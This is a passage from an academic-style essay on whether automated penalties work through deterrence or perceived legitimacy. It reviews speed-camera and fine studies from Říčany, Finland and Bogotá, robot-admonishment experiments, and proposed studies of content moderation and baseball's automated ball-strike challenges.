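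In Říčany, the fine stays the same for repeat offenders, insurers don't learn about tickets, and owners get no penalty points. A driver who already knew exactly how the system worked would therefore have no financial reason to change her driving after a ticket.

### What a ticket did

The police only send tickets to cars that go at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they never announced this threshold. In a 50 km/h zone, a driver who averages 64.1 km/h gets a ticket, while one who averages 63.9 doesn't. Drivers can't aim for a threshold they don't know about, so the two should differ only in the ticket. Comparing people just below and just above a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

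Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed over about four months and then looked at its trips during the four months after tickets began to go out for the day it reached that speed. They adjusted the comparison because some cars above the threshold, such as ambulances, never got a ticket and others got theirs late.

A ticket reduced the share of trips above the speed limit by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third. The share of trips fast enough to earn another ticket fell by 70 per cent, from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent. Average speed fell by only 1.5 km/h, partly because most trips were already within the limit.

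Dušek and Traxler also ran an event study, which compares the same car before and after its ticket arrives. A ticket always follows an unusually fast trip, so the next few trips would probably be slower even without it. They therefore left out the trip that triggered the ticket. Before the ticket arrived, 27 per cent of trips were over the limit. That share dropped by 7.4 percentage points in the first week and settled about 10 points below its original level. Among 4,291 cars that the cameras recorded regularly, drivers showed no sign of returning to their old habits even after two years, although some got a second ticket in that time.

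The size of the fine made much less difference. At 23 km/h over the limit, the fine rises from 900 crowns (about $39) to 1,900 ($82), but a comparison of drivers on either side of this cut-off found no clear extra effect on average. In the journal version of the paper, Dušek and Traxler (2022) call the effect of higher fines "small but imprecisely estimated". Traxler said more bluntly in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* (2020) that the amount of the fine "is not important for the change in behaviour". Weak evidence suggested that the higher fine reduced speeding further when traffic was light and drivers had more chance to speed.

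Two drivers on either side of the 23 km/h cut-off committed almost the same offence, and one paid twice as much. This does not test proportionality, because neither driver knew about the other and nobody asked them whether their fines were fair.

### How deterrence could explain it

Drivers could have slowed down without thinking any better of the cameras:

1. A driver speeds, nothing happens, and she concludes that she is unlikely to get caught.
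2. A ticket arrives, and she raises her estimate.
3. The expected cost of speeding, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, is now more than speeding is worth to her.
4. She slows down, and she keeps driving slowly for as long as she believes that the cameras will catch her.

Suppose hurrying through a speed-camera zone is worth 6 crowns to a driver who thinks she has a 1 in 300 chance of a 900-crown fine. The expected cost is 3 crowns, so she speeds. After a ticket she puts the chance at 1 in 50, which raises the expected cost to 18 crowns, and she stops. A 1,900-crown fine would raise it to 38 crowns, but 18 was already enough to stop her. Doubling a fine may therefore deter little additional speeding once drivers know that the cameras work.

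This is the same kind of learning from payoffs that could explain the falling violations in Locci and Massoni's public goods game. The records from Říčany give it some direct support. Dušek and Traxler put each car's trips in order and found that speeding increased in the period before the ticket, as if drivers were learning how much they could get away with. That pattern is hard to explain by a change in the cameras' legitimacy.

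Drivers did not learn where the threshold was. If they had, many would have settled at about 60 km/h, which is illegal but brings no ticket. Instead they mostly moved to speeds just under the limit, and trips between 7 and 14 km/h over it fell by about half. Dušek and Traxler call this *coarse updating*, because one ticket makes every speed above the limit seem risky. Drivers didn't know that the police never punished speeding below the threshold, so the fact that they gave it up is not evidence of respect for the law.

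For Kim and Phillips, the main limitation of this huge set of records is how little repeated punishment it contains. Only 17.5 per cent of the ticketed cars got a second ticket. Speeding by those cars fell by only 3 to 6 points in the ten weeks after the first ticket, and it fell more after the second. A machine that deters people well leaves few repeat offenders to study, and a driver who gets one ticket in four years has little evidence of how good its decisions are.

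### Late tickets and unpaid fines

Punishment is supposed to work better when it comes quickly. Almost half of the crime researchers surveyed for a later study thought speed played a major role in deterrence. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, tested this in Říčany in two ways. The first used delays from when the cameras were new, when late approvals and a backlog of paperwork held up some tickets by up to three months. For the second, the researchers had the town's software process about 11,000 tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks.

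Tickets reduced the likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 per cent, and delays in sending them made no reliable difference. This makes sense if drivers are learning how likely they are to get caught, because a ticket that arrives three months late still proves that the camera works. It fits less well with the idea that drivers comply because the authority has shown itself competent, since a town that takes three months to post a ticket looks less competent than one that takes three days. Still, drivers may see posting letters and judging offences as different skills.

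When a ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence, the share of owners who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 per cent. Dušek and Traxler think that a late ticket makes owners doubt that the town will enforce payment. Owners might also have less respect for a disorganised authority. A town could test these explanations by telling some owners, chosen at random, that its computer adds the late fee automatically. If doubt about enforcement is the reason, delay should reduce on-time payment less among these owners.

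Paying a fine is also a form of compliance. In the first study, cars whose owners paid slowed down by 8 to 11 points in the first three weeks, compared with 3 to 5 points for cars whose owners didn't. Perhaps some owners accepted the town's authority and others rejected it. Or the owners who didn't pay may have expected to get away with it, so the next ticket wouldn't frighten them either.

Larger fines also make people slightly less likely to pay on time. Traxler and Dušek (2025), in *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues*, estimate that raising a fine by 10 per cent lowers the rate of timely payment by 1.2 percentage points. This may be because people find larger fines unfair, but larger fines are also harder to pay and more tempting to ignore.

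### Where deterrence and legitimacy make different predictions

Both explanations predict that drivers will slow down near a camera after a ticket. They differ in other situations:

| Situation | If drivers fear getting caught | If drivers accept the cameras' authority |
|---|---|---|
| They know that no camera is operating | They speed again | They still keep to the limit |
| Their ticket was accurate but they think it unfair | They slow down as much as anyone | They slow down less, or not at all |
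| They see others get fair tickets but don't expect one themselves | They don't change | They slow down |
| The town keeps the speed limit but stops issuing fines | They speed again | Some of them still drive slowly |

The ticket in the second row has to be accurate. A driver who gets a ticket for speeding when she wasn't may decide that driving slowly won't protect her, so deterrence theory would also predict a weaker response.

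Říčany provides a small test of the first row. Two of its camera zones are separated by 1,080 metres of road without cameras, and a car's travel time between them gives its average speed. Ticketed cars did not speed up on this stretch to make up for lost time, but it's unclear whether they slowed down, because few cars made the trip and a traffic light on the way added a lot of random variation. Speeding also fell by about the same proportion in zones other than the one where a driver got a ticket, but those zones have cameras too.

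Bogotá is a better place to look because drivers know that nobody is measuring their speed away from the cameras. The city paints the camera poles in bright colours, and navigation apps show where they are. In *Behavioral responses to fines*, Ferro (2026) used a secret ticketing threshold like Říčany's to study about 137,000 vehicles. A ticket reduced the chance that a vehicle would be caught moderately speeding at a camera in the next six months by 77 per cent. Ferro used crashes as a stand-in for speeding in the rest of the city and found no significant change.

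This is what deterrence predicts, since drivers should slow down only where there are cameras. But the estimate for crashes is very imprecise. About 3.6 per cent of the unticketed vehicles crashed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a ticket runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. Ferro argues that the study would have detected a large effect, but these figures don't rule out that tickets prevented most crashes.

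Ticketed vehicles also got fewer fines for other traffic offences. Ferro suggests that their drivers had realised the city was enforcing its traffic laws. This is again a deterrence explanation, but greater respect for those laws would also lead to fewer fines.

A better test would measure how fast ticketed drivers go on roads where they know they can't be fined. Finland has about 500 roadside stations that record the speed of passing vehicles and generally have no enforcement camera. But the data are anonymous (Kaila, 2026, *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*), so researchers can't tell which drivers have had a ticket.

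### Fines that depend on income

Kaila studied how Finnish drivers respond to the size of a speeding fine. Drivers who exceed the limit by up to 20 km/h pay a fixed fine of at most €200. Above that, the fine depends on income and has no upper limit, and one ice hockey player paid about €120,000. A high earner who goes one kilometre per hour over this threshold can therefore pay far more than one who stays just within it.

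Kaila found no sign that drivers kept just below the cut-off, as many would if they knew this and acted on it. This was true even of the richest quarter. Drivers just above the cut-off paid about €200 more on average than those just below it, and were about 15 per cent less likely to commit another traffic offence in the next six months. By 12 months the difference in reoffending was no longer statistically significant. Kaila concludes that drivers don't understand the system until they are fined. They seem to assume that fines rise steadily with speed, and a fine much larger than they expected makes them more careful.

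The effect varied with income:

| Income group | Extra fine above the cut-off | Change in reoffending within six months (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | €52 | +0.1 |
| Second quarter | €103 | −2.4 |
| Third quarter | €187 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | €499 | −4.5 |

A driver in the highest income quarter might be angry about paying €499 more for one extra kilometre per hour. Or she might accept it as fair, because the fixed fine is only about 4 per cent of her monthly income but about 20 per cent for someone in the lowest quarter. Kaila didn't ask drivers whether they thought the system was fair, so the study can't show whether those who thought so responded differently.

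For every extra €100 in fines, reoffending fell by 0.9 points in the highest quarter and by 1.1 points across all drivers. The richest drivers may have responded most only because their fines rose the most, in which case fairness would explain little of the difference.

Kaila found that drivers with an earlier ticket responded about three times as strongly to a larger fine as first-time offenders did. This fits poorly with the deterrence account, because those drivers should have had less to learn from a new fine. Kaila urges caution because the two groups differed in other ways.

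The Finnish and Czech results differ on whether the size of a fine matters, possibly only because the increases differed in scale. Říčany's higher fine added about 4 per cent of an average month's wage, while the Finnish increase was worth about 8 per cent of an average month's net income. Heavier penalties can also do more than inform drivers. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) found that taking away German drivers' licences for a month made them 20 per cent less likely to reoffend within a year. Gehrsitz attributes this largely to the experience of the punishment rather than to drivers learning something new about the rules, and that experience could deter people without teaching them anything about their chances of getting caught.

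### When the same fine hits some people harder

In Bogotá everyone pays the same speeding fine, which is worth about 80 hours' work at the minimum wage. Ferro used a vehicle's market price as a rough guide to its owner's wealth, and found that tickets greatly reduced speeding among vehicles worth more than the city's median but had no significant effect on cheaper ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a fine deters people by hurting them, because the same fine should then affect the poor most.

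Ferro's explanation is that people accept a fine as a reason to change only if they think it is fair, and that poorer drivers see this one as too expensive. If this is right, it is good evidence for Kim and Phillips, because a disproportionate penalty from an automated system produces less compliance. But Ferro did not measure perceived fairness, and acknowledges that education, driving skill or trust in government could explain the difference instead.

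Deterrence could also explain this if poorer drivers don't expect to pay their fines. According to Ferro, wealthier drivers are more likely to pay, and the main consequence of not paying is exclusion from the formal job and used-car markets. A driver who already works informally and doesn't plan to sell her car has little to fear from a second ticket. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask drivers whether they thought the fine was fair and whether they expected to pay it.

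Ferro also reports that tickets made crashes more common among cheaper vehicles and less common among expensive ones, but these results are unreliable. The estimated fall among expensive vehicles is 3.9 percentage points, which is too large to take literally because only 1.5 per cent of the unticketed ones crashed at all. Ferro then tried a second method, based on the random assignment of the police officers who check the photographs, some of whom are stricter than others. With this method, tickets again reduced speeding only among expensive vehicles, but the effects on crashes disappeared.

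### Robots that tell people off

Robots that rebuke people in public usually can't fine them, so fear of a penalty should matter less. *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), the field experiment on pedestrians that Jois and Wagner describe, modelled a robot's approach on a human guard's. When the guard was about to tell someone off, he walked slightly faster than when he was being friendly (1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1) and cut the corner at the end. A robot that copied this approach got more pedestrians to stop using their phones than a robot that used the friendly one.

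An experiment published in 2018 seems to contradict this. Researchers put a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of an exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. It told people that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. If they kept coming, it spread its arms and raised its body to look taller. People who thought the robot was more aggressive were not significantly more or less likely to obey it.

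The conflict may come from the design of the second experiment. The robot spread its arms only at people who were already ignoring its first instruction, so only they saw its most aggressive behaviour. Even if the gesture turned some of them back, comparing the ratings of people who obeyed and people who didn't could easily hide the effect. The pedestrian experiment avoided this problem by comparing two ways of approaching people. The robots' requests also differed in difficulty, since putting a phone away is easier than walking to another door.

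Neither experiment can show whether compliance grows with experience, because each studied reactions to a brief encounter. Schneider, Kanda and colleagues note more recent findings that people ignore robots' rebukes. They observed pedestrians in a shopping mall to find out why, using cognitive dissonance theory, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. A pedestrian who knows she shouldn't be looking at her phone could relieve that discomfort by putting it away or by deciding that a robot's rebuke doesn't count.

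Longer trials have had more encouraging results. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) describes a robot guard that managed a queue at a public event for ten days. Many visitors did what it asked, though some ignored it. Most of those interviewed liked it, including some of the few it had told off. Another robot gave directions and polite rebukes in a shop for 13 days, and many customers and staff had a good impression of it.

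Although the trial lasted ten days, most visitors probably met the robot only once. The shop's staff are more useful for studying repeated exposure, since they could watch it deal with customers day after day. Researchers could have asked them every evening whether the robot was fair and whether it should be allowed to tell people off. The robot's design also aimed for no mistaken rebukes, which would make it a good test of whether people see a robot's authority as more legitimate when it makes no mistakes.

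### Content moderation and baseball

Social media platforms offer far more repeated penalties to study. Their software scores posts for how likely they are to break the rules, and can automatically remove those above a threshold. Researchers with access to the scores could compare users whose posts fell just above and just below the threshold, as Dušek and Traxler did with drivers, and count how often each group breaks the rules afterwards. Some users will have dozens of posts removed, so researchers could also test whether the tenth removal has a different effect from the first.

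Compliance would be harder to measure for automated content moderation than for speed cameras. Drivers' opinions of a camera don't affect how it measures their speed, but a user who resents moderation software can misspell a banned word to get past it. If researchers used the same software to count violations, they would count this user as compliant, so they would need people to read a sample of later posts. They could also compare users who got an explanation for a removal with users who didn't, to see whether people comply more when they understand the removal and think it fair.

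Baseball is also useful because everyone can see the machine's ruling. In Major League Baseball's challenge system, introduced for the 2026 season, a human umpire still decides whether each pitch is a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to a camera system, and the scoreboard then shows where the ball went. A team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

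Players could see hundreds of these rulings in a season, which is close to the long exposure that Kim and Phillips had in mind. But the picture on the scoreboard comes from the same system that made the ruling, so it shows the ruling without independently confirming it. A catcher with a good view of the pitch can compare the ruling with what he saw, while most fans have to trust it.

The number of challenges is a poor measure of that trust. If *p* is the chance that a challenge succeeds, *G* what the team gains when it does, and *L* the cost of losing a challenge, a player should appeal when:

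*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If losing a challenge hurts as much as winning one helps, a player should challenge whenever he thinks he is more likely than not to win. Late in a close game, winning a challenge helps more, so he should challenge even when he is less sure. Players might challenge more often as the season goes on because they trust the machine more, or because they have learned when a challenge is worth the risk.

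Players' acceptance of a ruling also shows little, because the rules give them no choice. Researchers could learn more by recording how often players complain after a ruling goes against them, and by asking them during the season whether the machine should decide every pitch. Even these measures might not show whether players would accept automated punishment, because a strike isn't a penalty for wrongdoing. A batter may come to trust a machine to track a pitch without wanting it to set the length of his suspension for throwing his bat.
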